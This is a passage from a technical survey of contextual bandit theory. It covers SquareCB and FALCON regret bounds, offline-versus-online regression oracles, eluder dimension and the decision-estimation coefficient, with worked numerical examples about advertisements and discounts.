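| Lipschitz functions of four inputs | 4 | T^0.833 | 100,000 |

A regret bound based on the number of parameters gives no guarantee for a neural network with a million weights until about 200 million rounds. Limiting the norms of the weights instead can remove the direct dependence on their number, but the regret then grows as T^(3/4) rather than √T.

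### Misspecification and a shorter route to the same rate

SquareCB also works when realizability holds only approximately. Suppose some function in F is within ε of the true average reward for every context and action. Foster and Rakhlin prove that, with γ adjusted for ε, the expected regret is at most

2√(KT · Reg) + 5ε√K · T.

The second term follows from the one-round inequality. The best function in the class has a squared error of up to ε² per round, and the minimum over γ of 2K/γ + (γ/4)ε² is ε√(2K). For ten actions, the second term is 0.016 per visitor when ε = 0.001 and 0.16 when ε = 0.01. It does not shrink with more data, but it does not depend on how rich the class is. Zhang's bound for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling has a term of the same order.

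Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. When rewards are linear and there are many more actions than features, earlier lower bounds show that the loss is at least of order ε√d · T. SquareCB loses less when there are few actions.

This theorem gives a short way to extend a finite-class guarantee. Replace F by the centers of a sup-norm cover at scale ε, often called an ε-net. The net is a finite class, and some center is within ε of f\*, so the net is misspecified by at most ε. With the aggregating algorithm as the oracle, Reg is 2H(ε), and the regret is at most

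2√(2KT · H(ε)) + 5ε√K · T.

For a class with d smooth parameters, setting ε = 1/T makes the second term at most 5√K, so the bound is of order √(KTd ln T). If H(ε) is (1/ε)^p, the two terms balance at ε = T^(−1/(2+p)), which again gives a rate of T^((1+p)/(2+p)). For p = 1, ten actions and a million rounds, the bound including constants is about 250,000, or 0.25 per visitor. The bound has the right rate, but the net is far too large to list.

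*Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* (2023) describes the same approach for Lipschitz rewards that depend on d context variables. It treats the discretized functions as a slightly misspecified class for another algorithm, FALCON. The misspecification adds regret of order T^((1+d)/(2+d)), the optimal rate.

The net needs a center close to f\* in sup-norm because the theorem allows an opponent to pick the contexts and the learner to pick the actions. A center that is close to f\* only on average could be far off at a few points, and the opponent could return to them in every round. The learner also has to fix the net before seeing any data. For thresholds, no finite net with ε below 1/2 exists, and Foster and Rakhlin's covers avoid this problem only because their contexts are i.i.d.

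### Where the optimal rate is still uncertain

Foster and Rakhlin state that the assumptions behind their optimal rate can be relaxed, but only for some values of p. The table shows where their results give a rate of T^((1+p)/(2+p)), ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on K.

| Contexts | Class and entropy | Values of p |
|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. | Separate function for each action, empirical entropy | All |
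| i.i.d. | Any class, empirical entropy | 1 and above |
| Chosen by an opponent | Any class, sequential entropy | 2 and below |
| Chosen by an opponent | Any class, sup-norm entropy | All |

The last row, for Lipschitz functions, follows from the net argument because their sup-norm entropy has the same exponent as their empirical entropy. The uncertain cases are therefore classes without a small sup-norm cover. With i.i.d. contexts, these are classes with p below 1 whose actions share parameters. The uniform inequality of Krishnamurthy and colleagues often helps if such a class has finite pseudo-dimension. When an opponent chooses the contexts, the uncertain cases are classes with p above 2.

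Rakhlin and Sridharan proved in 2014 that when sequential entropy grows as (1/ε)^p, the best possible Reg for online regression is of order T^(p/(2+p)) for p below 2 but the larger T^(1−1/p) for p above 2. Their lower bounds match these rates up to logarithms. For p = 4, Reg is of order T^0.75, which gives SquareCB a regret bound of order T^0.875, while the lower bound for bandits is of order T^0.833. With a million rounds, T^0.875 is about 178,000 and T^0.833 is about 100,000.

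For general p, the two exponents, 1 − 1/(2p) and 1 − 1/(2+p), differ by at most 0.043, with the largest difference at p ≈ 4.8. Over a million rounds, the two bounds differ by a factor of at most 1.8.

The worse rate may come from requiring a stronger guarantee from the oracle than SquareCB needs. Rakhlin and Sridharan's guarantee covers arbitrary rewards, and an opponent who controls the rewards can make the learner lose an amount proportional to ε in each round where a center is off by ε. When the rewards are f\* plus noise, the average loss is only ε². SquareCB's proof still works if the oracle only keeps its total squared distance from f\* below Reg, so the lower bounds for regression do not show that T^0.875 is the best possible rate for bandits. However, the aggregating algorithm needs a fixed list of candidates, and in a sequential cover the nearest center can change with the path the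 data take.

Using a different loss for the regression does not obviously help. SquareCB can use an oracle for any strongly convex loss, including log loss, which scores predicted probabilities. But *Online Nonparametric Regression with General Loss Functions* (2015) finds that the best rates for a wide range of losses change at p = 2, with the same T^(1−1/p) rate for p > 2. *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy* (2025) finds that the best rates for log loss also change at p = 2.

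The best dependence on K is also unclear. Foster and Rakhlin's upper bound contains the factor K^((1+p)/(2+p)), which is about 4.6 for ten actions and p = 1. Their proof uses a cover whose log size is of order (1/ε)^p, but the log size is K times as large when each action has its own function. With this correction, the same argument gives a factor of K, or 10 in the example. Repeating the lower-bound construction with K actions in each context gives a lower bound with the factor K^(1/(2+p)), or about 2.2.

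For linear rewards, SquareCB's bound of √(dKT ln(T/d)) grows with the square root of K, while an older algorithm's regret grows only with powers of ln K. The older algorithm requires an opponent who fixes the contexts in advance, and Foster and Rakhlin asked whether the √K factor is necessary when the opponent can react to the learner. The 2026 lower bound for adaptive action sets, of order d^(3/4)·√T for K = d, shows that such an opponent does force some increase in regret. SquareCB's bound in that case is d√T, up to logarithms, which is larger than the lower bound by a factor of d^(1/4).

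## Using offline regression on data collected in batches

SquareCB needs an online regression oracle, which is hard to build for general classes. Statisticians have proved error bounds for offline regression over a wide range of infinite classes, but their theorems assume independent observations. A bandit learner can supply independent observations if it changes its behavior only a few times.

### FALCON

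Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020), in *Bypassing the Monster*, built an algorithm on this idea and proved that it reaches the best possible rate of regret. The version for infinite classes, FALCON+, works as follows:

1. It divides the rounds into epochs of growing length. In the simplest schedule, epoch m ends at round 2^m, so each epoch is as long as all the earlier ones together.
2. At the start of each epoch, it fits one regressor to the data from the previous epoch and ignores anything older. In the first epoch it has no data and picks actions uniformly at random.
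3. It sets a parameter γ to ½√(K/E(n)), where n is the number of rounds in the previous epoch and E(n) is a bound on the average squared error of the fit.
4. In every round of the epoch, it picks an action by SquareCB's rule, in which an action that looks worse than the best by u has probability 1/(K + γu).

SquareCB keeps γ fixed, but here γ grows from epoch to epoch. With three advertisements whose predicted rewards are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, raising γ from 100 to 1,000 cuts the share of visitors who see the second one from 8% to 1%.

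The regressor and γ stay fixed within an epoch, so the site uses the same rule for every visitor in it. If the contexts are i.i.d., each visitor contributes an independent draw of a context, an advertisement and a click. This restores the ghost-sample argument, because changing one visitor's click no longer affects how the site treats the others in the epoch. Empirical covers and the standard theorems of statistical learning apply again, without trees or a special martingale inequality.

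Independence also helps when the actions form a continuum. The learner doesn't react to rewards until the epoch ends, so it can't steer its data towards a wrong threshold by halving an interval after every reward. Finding a good action in a continuum can still be hard, but the regression no longer adds to the difficulty.

### The condition on the oracle

FALCON+ accepts any regression procedure that meets one condition. Fix an action rule and give the procedure n independent observations collected with it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared distance between the fitted regressor and f\*, on new contexts and actions drawn in the same way, must be at most E(n). The regret is then typically of order

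√(K · E(T)) · T.

The table gives E(n) and the resulting regret for some classes, without constants and with some logarithms omitted.

| Class | E(n) | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| N functions | ln N / n | √(KT ln N) |
| Linear, d features | d/n | √(KT(d + ln T)) |
| Pseudo-dimension d | d ln n / n | √(dKT ln T) |
| Metric entropy (1/ε)^p | n^(−2/(2+p)) | √K · T^((1+p)/(2+p)) |

The third row comes from substituting the standard regression bound for independent data into the theorem. It covers thresholds, and actions may share parameters. The fourth row covers i.i.d. contexts with p below 1 and actions that share parameters, a case that Foster and Rakhlin's results leave uncertain. For p above 2, the chaining bound for least squares over the whole class is only n^(−1/p), so the learner needs another procedure, such as choosing among the centers of a cover.

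For linear rewards, the bound contains d + ln T, where earlier bounds contain d ln T. With 20 features and a million rounds, these are about 34 and 276. Simchi-Levi and Xu point out that no algorithm can avoid the product d ln T when an opponent fixes the contexts in advance, so the linear problem is easier with i.i.d. contexts.

They also give an example with neural networks that does not rely on counting weights. If each action has its own reward function with β derivatives in d context variables, a known theorem on network regression leads to regret of order T^((β+2d)/(2β+2d)), up to logarithms. For two derivatives and four variables, the exponent is 0.83. The best possible exponent for classes with the same entropy is 0.75, so the network bound is not optimal.

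The proof doesn't require f\* to belong to the class, as long as E(n) is a correct bound. If some regressor is within ε of f\* everywhere, adding ε² to E(n) adds a term of order ε√K · T to the regret, as it does for SquareCB. Bounds on the expected regret also hold for heavy-tailed rewards, provided that the gap between the best and worst actions' mean rewards, averaged over contexts, is at most √K. The learner can then use regression methods for heavy-tailed independent data and doesn't need a sup-norm cover.

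### Why old data suffice for a new rule

The fit for the current epoch has a small error on the actions the site took in the previous epoch, but the site now acts differently. The prediction for an advertisement the site rarely showed before could be badly wrong. The one-round inequality behind SquareCB doesn't rule this out, because it bounds regret using the error on the actions the site takes now.

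The proof looks at policies instead. For any policy π, let V(π) be the average over contexts of 1/p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the learner, in the previous epoch, took the action that π recommends. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the fit misjudges the average reward of π by at most √(V(π) · E(n)). Under the rule in step 4, 1/p(x) is at most K + γu, so

V(π) ≤ K + γ × (predicted regret of π).

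The learner therefore has plenty of data about policies that looked good and less about those that looked bad. By induction over the epochs, Simchi-Levi and Xu show that the true regret of every policy is at most twice its predicted regret plus 5.15K/γ, and that the same holds with the two exchanged. A policy that looked very bad was therefore bad, and estimating it poorly does little harm. The learner's predicted regret is at most K/γ, so its true regret is at most 7.15K/γ per round, or about 14√(K · E(n)).

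This argument covers every policy without a union bound, because a single regressor determines all the predicted rewards. The bound depends on the reward class only through E(n).

The constant 14 makes the bound loose. Suppose there are ten advertisements and a million regressors, the confidence level is 95%, and E(n) is 16 times the logarithm of the ratio of the class size to the permitted failure probability, divided by n. In the epoch that ends at about one million visitors, the bound on regret is 1.7 per visitor, which is uninformative because regret per visitor cannot exceed 1. The bound falls below 0.1 after about 270 million visitors. SquareCB's theorem gives a bound of about 0.12 at one million visitors.

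For finite classes, the original FALCON fits all the data collected so far instead of only the last epoch's, because a union bound over martingales covers dependent data. Its regret is of order √(KT ln(N ln T/δ)), which improves on the 2012 bound by replacing T with ln T inside the logarithm.

### Number of fits, and the price

Over a million rounds, SquareCB updates its oracle a million times, whereas epochs that double in length require 19 regressions. If the learner knows the number of rounds T in advance, it can end epoch m at round 2T^(1−2^(−m)). The epochs then end at about 2,000, 63,000, 356,000, 843,000 and one million, so four regressions suffice. In general, the first schedule needs on the order of ln T regressions and the second on the order of ln ln T, but the regret bound for the second is larger by a factor of ln ln T.

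Rewards may also arrive late, as long as they arrive before the next fit. This suits clinical trials, where doctors often learn the results of many treatments at once.

The drawback is that contexts must be i.i.d. The proof uses this assumption to make the data independent and to ensure that a small average error on one epoch's visitors carries over to the next epoch's. When the opponent always picks the midpoint of the remaining interval, a perfect fit to all past visitors does not help with the next one.

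### Turning offline estimates into online ones

Offline regression software would be more useful if a general method could convert its fits into online predictions for arbitrary contexts. The reverse conversion is easy, since averaging an online method's successive predictors gives an offline predictor.

*Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* studies a learner that sees the contexts but not the rewards. In each round, the learner receives a new fit whose total error on the past contexts is at most β, and it must predict well at the next context, which an opponent may choose. For a finite class of N functions, least squares provides such fits with β of order ln N.

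Using the latest fit directly can fail badly. Suppose there are a million contexts and f\* is 0 at all of them. A fit that is 0 at every context seen so far and 1 everywhere else matches the past data perfectly but is wrong at each new context. The paper proves that any learner that uses only the latest fit can have an error proportional to N, even if β is zero. Storing the earlier fits does not help unless the learner also stores the contexts.

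A learner that remembers both can do much better. It keeps every regressor that agrees with all past fits up to the permitted error β, and predicts with a random one of these. If half of the survivors are wrong at a new context and there is no noise, the next fit eliminates them, so a class of a million functions allows about 20 such halvings. With noisy fits, the total error is of order

(β + 1) · ln N,

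and for some classes no conversion improves on this. Since β is itself of order ln N, conversion turns ln N into (ln N)². In SquareCB's regret bound, this costs a factor of √(ln N), or 3.7 for a million regressors.

Most of these theorems are for finite classes. They are expected to extend to infinite classes through sequential measures of size, but the paper does not prove this. It does prove one result for infinite classes, for noiseless labels of 0 and 1. In that case, conversion with error sublinear in T is possible exactly when the class has finite Littlestone dimension, which is the depth of the deepest tree of contexts on which the class can match every sequence of labels. Thresholds can match the labels on every path of the midpoint tree, so their Littlestone dimension is infinite and no conversion achieves sublinear error for them.

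The method behind this result relies on later fits being accurate at earlier contexts. The average of the next M fits therefore predicts well at the current context, but the learner has to wait M rounds to compute it. The proof feeds these averages to an online learner that can handle delayed feedback. A longer delay makes the averages more accurate but slows the online learner.

The learner that keeps a list of survivors is also far too slow for large classes, and the paper proves that no fast conversion works for every class if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and modern cryptography assumes they exist. Under this assumption, some classes have perfect offline fits that can be computed quickly, yet every fast conversion has an expected error of at least T/4. The construction uses fits that lie outside the class, and the paper leaves open whether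 fits from inside the class would make fast conversion possible.

The exception is predicting the whole distribution of outcomes rather than its mean. An accurate fit produces realistic samples, so the learner can draw outcomes from the fitted distributions and feed them to an online algorithm. Conversion is then fast whenever a fast online algorithm exists.

With i.i.d. contexts and K actions, the offline fits can be used directly as online predictions, with a total error of order √(KTβ) up to logarithms. The dependence on T and β is the best possible for fits used this way. Putting this error into SquareCB's bound gives regret of order (KT)^(3/4) · β^(1/4). (The paper prints K^(1/4), but its two bounds combine to K^(3/4).) For K = 10, a million rounds and β = 13.8, that is about 340,000, compared with 11,800 for FALCON's √(KTβ), both without constants. FALCON's proof therefore gives a smaller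 regret bound than this reduction to online regression.

### Recent algorithms and their treatment of infinite classes

Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, generalize FALCON to large action sets. For each visitor, their algorithm OE2D picks a distribution over actions by weighing the predicted reward the distribution gives up against how poorly data drawn from it would predict the rewards of the alternatives. With K unrelated actions, this gives FALCON's rule. For finite classes the regret is of order √(DT ln N), up to logarithms, where D is K for unrelated actions and proportional to d when rewards in each context are linear in d features.

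The paper proves its main theorem for any reward class with an offline regression error bound, including infinite classes, but it derives rates only for finite ones. Substituting the regression error for a class of pseudo-dimension q gives a regret bound of √(DqT ln T).

Qin and Zhang also relax the requirement that contexts be i.i.d. If the density of contexts in each round is at most ρ times that of some base distribution, the regret grows by a factor of ρ^(3/2), which is about 2.8 for ρ = 2. This does not help with thresholds against the midpoint opponent, who picks a different single point in every round, because ρ would then have to be at least T.

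Levy and Mansour analyze policy optimization, a family of methods popular in reinforcement learning. After each round, their algorithm raises the probabilities of actions with low estimated losses. To encourage exploration, it subtracts a bonus from the estimated loss of any action its earlier policies would rarely have taken in the current context. Computing the bonus requires replaying all earlier policies for each new visitor, which takes about 500 billion steps for a million visitors. The regret is of order √(KT ln N), up to logarithmic factors. In tests on 18 small datasets, the method performed about as well as its competitors.

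The paper mentions infinite classes but does not work out the extension to them. Because the policy changes in every round, FALCON's shortcut does not apply, and the extension requires tools for dependent data.

*Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation* uses online regression and allows an adversary to pick the contexts. The learner shows up to m of A items and observes a reward for each one. Regression on the total reward would give regret of order m√(AT ln N), while regression on the separate rewards gives √(mAT ln N), which is smaller by a factor of 2.2 when m = 5. The theorem assumes a finite class, but the paper mentions a bound of √(mAdT) for linear rewards through discretization. Its oracle comes from a standard reduction that multiplies an online method's regret by m, so the approach should also work for other classes with good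 online oracles.

*Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2025) adds a safety constraint. Each action has an unknown cost as well as a reward, and the expected cost must stay below a limit for every visitor, as with side effects in a drug trial. The learner starts with one action known to be safe. It keeps all cost functions that fit the data and allows only mixtures of actions that are safe under all of them. With finitely many actions, the regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and with high probability the learner never breaks the constraint.

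This result is proved for infinite classes, but under strong conditions. The sup-norm entropy of both classes must grow only as a power of ln(1/ε), which excludes thresholds and Lipschitz functions. The cost class must also contain all mixtures of its members, and the paper explains that small entropy alone is not enough for costs. The learner refits in every round, so its offline oracle has to be accurate on data the learner chose, which is a stronger requirement than FALCON+ places on its oracle.

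| Work | Regression | Contexts | Infinite reward classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Zhang | Offline, about ln T fits | i.i.d., or mild drift | Proved, rates only for finite classes |
| Levy and Mansour | Offline, every round | i.i.d. | Mentioned |
| *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits* | Online | Chosen by an opponent | Linear case mentioned |
| Hu and colleagues | Offline, every round | i.i.d. | Proved for small sup-norm entropy |

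### Choosing between online and offline regression

The choice between offline and online regression usually depends on the contexts. If they can change in ways the site can't bound, the site needs online regression and a reward class with a good online oracle. Threshold functions have no such oracle, so the class has to change, for example by replacing the jump with a steep but smooth curve.

If the contexts are close to i.i.d., offline regression handles more classes. It is the natural choice for thresholds, decision trees and other classes with a small pseudo-dimension but no useful sup-norm cover. It also suits sites that receive rewards late or cannot retrain a large model often.

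For d smooth parameters and i.i.d. contexts, online and offline regression both give regret of order √(dKT ln T), so the choice between them depends more on practical matters. Linear models have fast online methods, and SquareCB's constants are much smaller than FALCON's, which matters with a million visitors or fewer. Engineers already train neural networks on stored data, which suits offline regression, but E(n) is rarely known, and FALCON+ needs a value for it to set γ. If that value is too small, the site explores too little and the guarantee no longer applies.

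A site that starts with offline regression can switch to online regression later without redesigning its exploration. SquareCB (online) and FALCON (offline) share the same action rule, and Qin and Zhang prove more generally that any action distribution that meets their criterion for offline regression also meets the one for online regression, up to small terms.

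## Measuring the cost of exploration when actions are many or continuous

FALCON and SquareCB have regret bounds of the form √(K · T · estimation error), where K is the number of actions and T is the number of rounds. A good cover or a good regression method makes the estimation error finite for an infinite reward class, but the bound is still infinite for a continuum of actions because K is infinite.

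A reward class can have small metric entropy and still require the learner to try a very large number of actions. Suppose a site can place a banner at any position a between 0 and 1, and only positions very close to an unknown θ earn anything: f(a) = max(0, 1 − 1000·|a − θ|). Moving θ by one billionth changes no prediction by more than one millionth. Over T = 1 million rounds, 500 million centers therefore cover the class at scale 1/T, and the metric entropy is only about 20. But every position more than 0.001 from θ earns zero, so the learner may have to try about 500 positions before it earns anything. If the site has ten such settings, all of which must be nearly right, the entropy rises to about 200 and the number of combinations to try rises to 500¹⁰, or about 10²⁷.

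### Optimism and the eluder dimension

A common exploration strategy is optimism. The learner keeps a confidence set of regressors that fit the data well, computes the highest reward that any of them predicts for each action, and takes the action with the highest such value. If f\* is in the set, the regret in a round is at most the width of the set at the chosen action, which is the gap between the highest and lowest predictions there. This holds because the best action cannot earn more than its own optimistic value, which is no higher than the chosen action's. The learner therefore loses reward only when it is uncertain about the action it takes, and taking that action reduces the uncertainty.

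*Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) introduces the eluder dimension of a function class, which measures how often a learner can be uncertain about the action it takes. An action is ε-independent of a list of earlier actions if two functions in the class have squared differences that sum to at most ε² on the earlier actions, but differ by more than ε on the new one. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every action is ε′-independent of those before it. The name comes from the example of a politician who wants to keep reporters from working out her position, although everything she tells them must be new.

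A shop can offer a discount of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%. Visitors buy if the discount reaches some unknown level, though they may not buy at any discount. The shop tries the discounts in rising order and sells nothing.

| Discount tried | Two functions that agree on all earlier discounts | Their predictions here |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | "buy from 10%" and "never buy" | 1 and 0 |
| 20% | "buy from 20%" and "never buy" | 1 and 0 |
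| 30% | "buy from 30%" and "never buy" | 1 and 0 |
| 40% | "buy from 40%" and "never buy" | 1 and 0 |
| 50% | "buy from 50%" and "never buy" | 1 and 0 |

Each discount is independent of the ones before it, so the eluder dimension is 5. A shop that tried 50% first and sold nothing would know the outcome for all five, but the eluder dimension is the length of the longest such sequence. With a continuum of discounts, the sequence can be arbitrarily long, so threshold functions on [0,1] have infinite eluder dimension even though their pseudo-dimension is 1.

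The regret bound follows from a counting argument. Suppose the confidence set contains the regressors whose predictions on past actions are within a total squared distance β of the least-squares fit. Any two of them then differ by at most 4β in total on the past data. If the set is wider than ε at the chosen action, two of them differ by more than ε there. Whenever that action depends on a group of earlier actions, the same two functions must also have differed by more than ε² in total on that group. The action can therefore depend on fewer than 4β/ε² separate groups. But if there have been many wide rounds, the definition of the dimension forces some action to depend on many groups, because a group that can still grow without dependence is itself an eluder sequence. So the number of rounds with width above ε is at most

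(4β/ε² + 1) × (eluder dimension at scale ε).

Adding up the widths gives regret of order

√(eluder dimension × metric entropy × T),

up to a logarithmic factor, with both measures taken at scale 1/T². The metric entropy enters through β, which has to be large enough to keep f\* in the set. Russo and Van Roy use a sup-norm cover for this. The eluder dimension takes the place of K, so the set of actions can be infinite. The same bound holds for Thompson sampling, on average over the prior, which matters because finding the most optimistic action can be a very hard optimization problem.

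### Values for common classes

For linear rewards with d features, the eluder dimension is of order d ln(1/ε), because each observation narrows the confidence set in the direction of the chosen feature vector and there are only d linearly independent directions. Foster and Rakhlin make this precise with a potential argument. They show that if each round's width is measured relative to the size of the confidence set, the squared widths over T rounds sum to at most 2d ln(1 + T/d), which is about 430 for 20 features and a million rounds.

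The resulting regret is of order d√T · ln T, or 276,000 in this example, ignoring constants. For the same linear class, SquareCB's bound of √(dKT ln(T/d)) is 46,500 with ten actions, and it exceeds the optimistic algorithm's bound once there are more than about 350 actions.

*Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) examines which other classes have a small eluder dimension. It uses a slightly smaller version of the dimension, in which one of the two functions is always f\*. This version suffices for the known applications.

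| Class | Eluder dimension | Metric entropy |
|---|---|---|
| K unrelated actions | K | K ln(1/ε) |
| Linear, d features | d ln(1/ε) | d ln(1/ε) |
| Generalized linear, largest slope r times the smallest | at most r²d ln(1/ε) | d ln(1/ε) |
| Thresholds on n levels | n | ln n |
| Products of chosen signs among d signs (parities) | at most d | d |
| One ReLU unit, d inputs | at least (R/4ε)^(d/2) | d ln(R/ε) |

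The two columns agree up to constants for linear functions and for parities. Parities also show that a class can have a small eluder dimension even when a generalized linear model needs many features to represent it, since representing all parities on d signs this way takes about 2^(d/2) features.

The last row concerns the ReLU unit, the building block of most neural networks. It computes a linear function of its inputs and replaces negative values by zero, and R limits the size of its weights. Such a unit can be zero over almost the whole unit sphere and rise to a peak in one small region. Many such regions fit on the sphere without overlapping, and a reward of zero in one does not rule out a peak in any of the others. The banner problem has the same structure. For 20 inputs, weights of size up to 20 and peaks of height one half, the bound gives at least 10¹⁰ regions.

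Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) proved the ReLU result independently in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. They also showed that an optimistic learner with a class of small neural networks can need exponentially many rounds even when the true reward is linear, because the class also contains networks with a peak in some untried direction, and the learner keeps trying new directions to find it.

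**Logistic models.** The factor r² in the table is large for click data. The logistic curve is about 25 times steeper at a click rate of 50% than at 1%, so r² is over 600. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, proved that some such factor is unavoidable, because the eluder dimension of a logistic model can grow exponentially with S, the largest allowed size of the parameter vector. The exponent in their bound is at most S/4300, so the bound matters only for very large S. For click rates around 1%, S is about 4.6 and the bound adds nothing.

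The remedy is to localize the eluder dimension by counting only sequences at small scales, which involve only functions already close to f\*. The localized dimension of a logistic model is again of order d, up to logarithms, and functions farther away add a term to the regret that grows only logarithmically with T. The leading term is then of order d√(η · T), up to logarithmic factors, where η is the average cost of the best action. If η is 1%, this term is ten times smaller than if η were 1.

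For now this improvement is mostly theoretical, because the other term contains e^S. With 20 features, S = 4.6 and a million rounds, that term exceeds six billion even if its unspecified constant is 1. Unlike much earlier work, the theorem requires only that average costs follow a logistic model, not that the model generate the costs themselves.

### Where optimism fails

Optimism can fail even with two actions if there are many contexts. It fails on the class described earlier, where choosing uniformly among plausible actions also wastes effort. Suppose the good action always earns 1/2 and the bad one always earns 0, and each of the N wrong regressors errs in a single context, where it predicts 0 for the good action and 1 for the bad one.

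When a context appears for the first time, no past observation contradicts the regressor that is wrong there. The optimistic value of the bad action is therefore 1 and that of the good action is 1/2, so the learner takes the bad action and loses 1/2. This happens at every new context, no matter how small the confidence set is. If a million visitors arrive with a million different contexts, the regret is 500,000. If their contexts are instead drawn at random from a million equally likely ones, about 63% of the possible contexts appear and the regret is about 316,000. With its constants included, SquareCB's theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the regret is at most about 51,000 in both cases.

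The optimistic learner's regret grows with N, whereas the data needed for prediction grow with ln N. The eluder bound is consistent with this. In a contextual problem, the eluder sequence consists of context-action pairs, and here it has length N because each new context gives no information about the others. Linear functions avoid this growth because any context can differ from earlier ones in only d directions.

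Optimism fails here because it chooses actions whose reward might be high, regardless of how much can be gained. In each context, only one of the N wrong regressors recommends the bad action, and learning that action's reward helps only in that context. *Upper Counterfactual Confidence Bounds* keeps optimism but averages the uncertainty over the distribution of contexts, so uncertainty about one context in a million gets a weight of one millionth.

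### A one-round game between regret and information

The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures the cost of exploration without committing the learner to optimism. It is the value of a game that lasts one round. The learner has a prediction ĝ of the reward of each action and chooses a distribution p over actions. An opponent then picks the true reward function g from a class G. The learner pays its average regret and gets back γ times its average squared prediction error, because large errors are informative:

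DEC = min over p, max over g in G, of [average over a drawn from p of (max g − g(a) − γ(ĝ(a) − g(a))²)],

for the worst prediction ĝ in the class.

Suppose there are K unrelated actions and ĝ is 1/2 for all of them. By symmetry, the learner can do no better than choose uniformly. The opponent's best reply is to raise one action by (K − 1)/(2γ) and lower the others by 1/(2γ). The value of the game is then (K − 1)/(4γ). With K = 10 and γ = 100, one action earns 0.545 and the others 0.495. The learner loses 0.045 on average and is credited 0.0225 for its estimation errors, which leaves a value of 0.0225. The opponent does not raise the one action further because the regret would grow linearly but the credit quadratically.

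A learner that always took one action would do much worse, because the opponent could set another action's reward to 1 and the learner would lose 1/2 without ever seeing an error.

When the predictions are unequal, SquareCB's rule still keeps the value of order K/γ, because its one-round inequality bounds the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) of K unrelated actions.

The DEC gives a regret bound by addition. In each round the regret is at most the DEC plus γ times the squared error, so over T rounds

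regret ≤ T × DEC + γ × (total estimation error).

With contexts, the learner plays the game separately in each round, using the functions of the action that F allows in the current context, and the bound uses the context where the DEC is largest. If the DEC is D/γ, the best γ gives regret of order √(D · T · estimation error). An infinite reward class affects the second term of the regret bound through its estimation error, which earlier sections bounded, and the DEC measures the cost of exploration. The DEC also gives lower bounds on the regret of any algorithm, although these do not always match the upper bounds.

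If the reward in each context is linear in the action's d-dimensional feature vector, the DEC is of order d/γ, even with infinitely many actions. For example, if the feature vectors fill the unit ball, the learner can play each of the d coordinate directions with probability 1/d. An error of size Δ on any action then produces an average squared error of at least Δ²/d. The opponent gains Δ in regret and gives up γΔ²/d, for a net gain of at most d/(4γ). For other sets of feature vectors, a classical theorem on experimental design guarantees a distribution with the same property. When the predictions differ across actions, the learner shifts probability towards actions with higher predicted rewards.

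### Large eluder dimension, small DEC

A small eluder dimension within each context implies a small DEC, but the converse is false. In the discount example, suppose the shop only wants to make sales. The highest discount sells at least as well as any other, whatever the threshold, so the shop can offer it to everyone and have no regret. The DEC is therefore zero, but the eluder dimension is infinite when discounts vary continuously.

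Qin and Zhang study a less trivial case, known as a cheating code. There are 2ᵏ advertisements, exactly one of which gets clicks, and k survey questions whose answers give that advertisement's number in binary. The survey questions earn little, so an optimistic learner never asks them and tries the advertisements one at a time. The game favors asking them because their answers are so informative.

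For such a problem, Qin and Zhang bound an offline counterpart of the DEC by a term of order √(k/γ) + k/γ. By contrast, a measure based on the worst sequence of actions, like the eluder dimension, is of order 2ᵏ until the scale ε limits it. With k = 20, a million regressors and a million rounds, the resulting regret (k ln N)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) is about 65,000. A bound that used 2²⁰ in place of K would be 3.8 million. The rate is T^(2/3) because the learner has to use some rounds for queries that yield no reward, and the √(k/γ) term reflects this loss.

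Qin and Zhang also give a procedure that computes a good exploration distribution, whereas an earlier proof only showed that one exists. At each step, the procedure adds probability to the action with the best combination of high predicted reward and poor coverage so far. Coverage is hard to evaluate exactly for general classes, so they replace it with simpler upper bounds. They leave open which structural property of a class determines the value of the game.

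### Making infinite action sets manageable

**Embedding the actions.** An advertisement's text and image can be turned into a vector of, say, 50 numbers. If the reward in context x is the inner product of this vector and some vector θ(x), the exploration factor is 50, whether there are a thousand advertisements or a continuum. The function θ can be arbitrarily complicated, such as a neural network that takes the visitor's history as input, and its complexity affects only the estimation error. With a million advertisements, replacing the number of actions K by d = 50 divides the regret bound by about 140. Zhu developed efficient algorithms for this setting and tested them on datasets with millions of actions.

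If the embedding misses features that change the reward by up to ε, the regret may contain a term of order ε√d · T. For d = 50 and ε = 0.01, this term is about 0.07 per visitor.

A known nonlinear function, such as the logistic curve, may also be applied to the inner product. Qin and Zhang's regret bound is then multiplied by r, the ratio of the function's largest slope to its smallest. For the logistic curve, r is about 25 when click rates range from 1% to 50%.

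When the actions have no such structure, the learner can compete with a smoothed benchmark, which is weaker than the best single action. The learner fixes a base distribution μ over actions and a smoothness level τ, then competes with the best distribution whose density is at most τ times that of μ at every action. If μ is uniform and τ = 10, the benchmark is the average reward of the best tenth of the actions. If μ is uniform over K actions and τ = K, the benchmark is the reward of the best single action.

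*Infinite Action Contextual Bandits with Reusable Data Exhaust* describes a 2022 algorithm by Zhu and Mineiro that adapts SquareCB's rule to this benchmark. The algorithm draws an action from μ and keeps it with probability τ/(τ + γu), where u is the predicted gap to the best action. Otherwise it takes the action with the best prediction. For τ = 10 and γ = 100, it keeps on average half of the drawn actions predicted to be 0.1 worse than the best and about one in six of those predicted to be 0.5 worse. Its regret against the smoothed benchmark is of order √(τ · T · Reg), where Reg is the regret of the online regression oracle, so τ replaces K in the bound.

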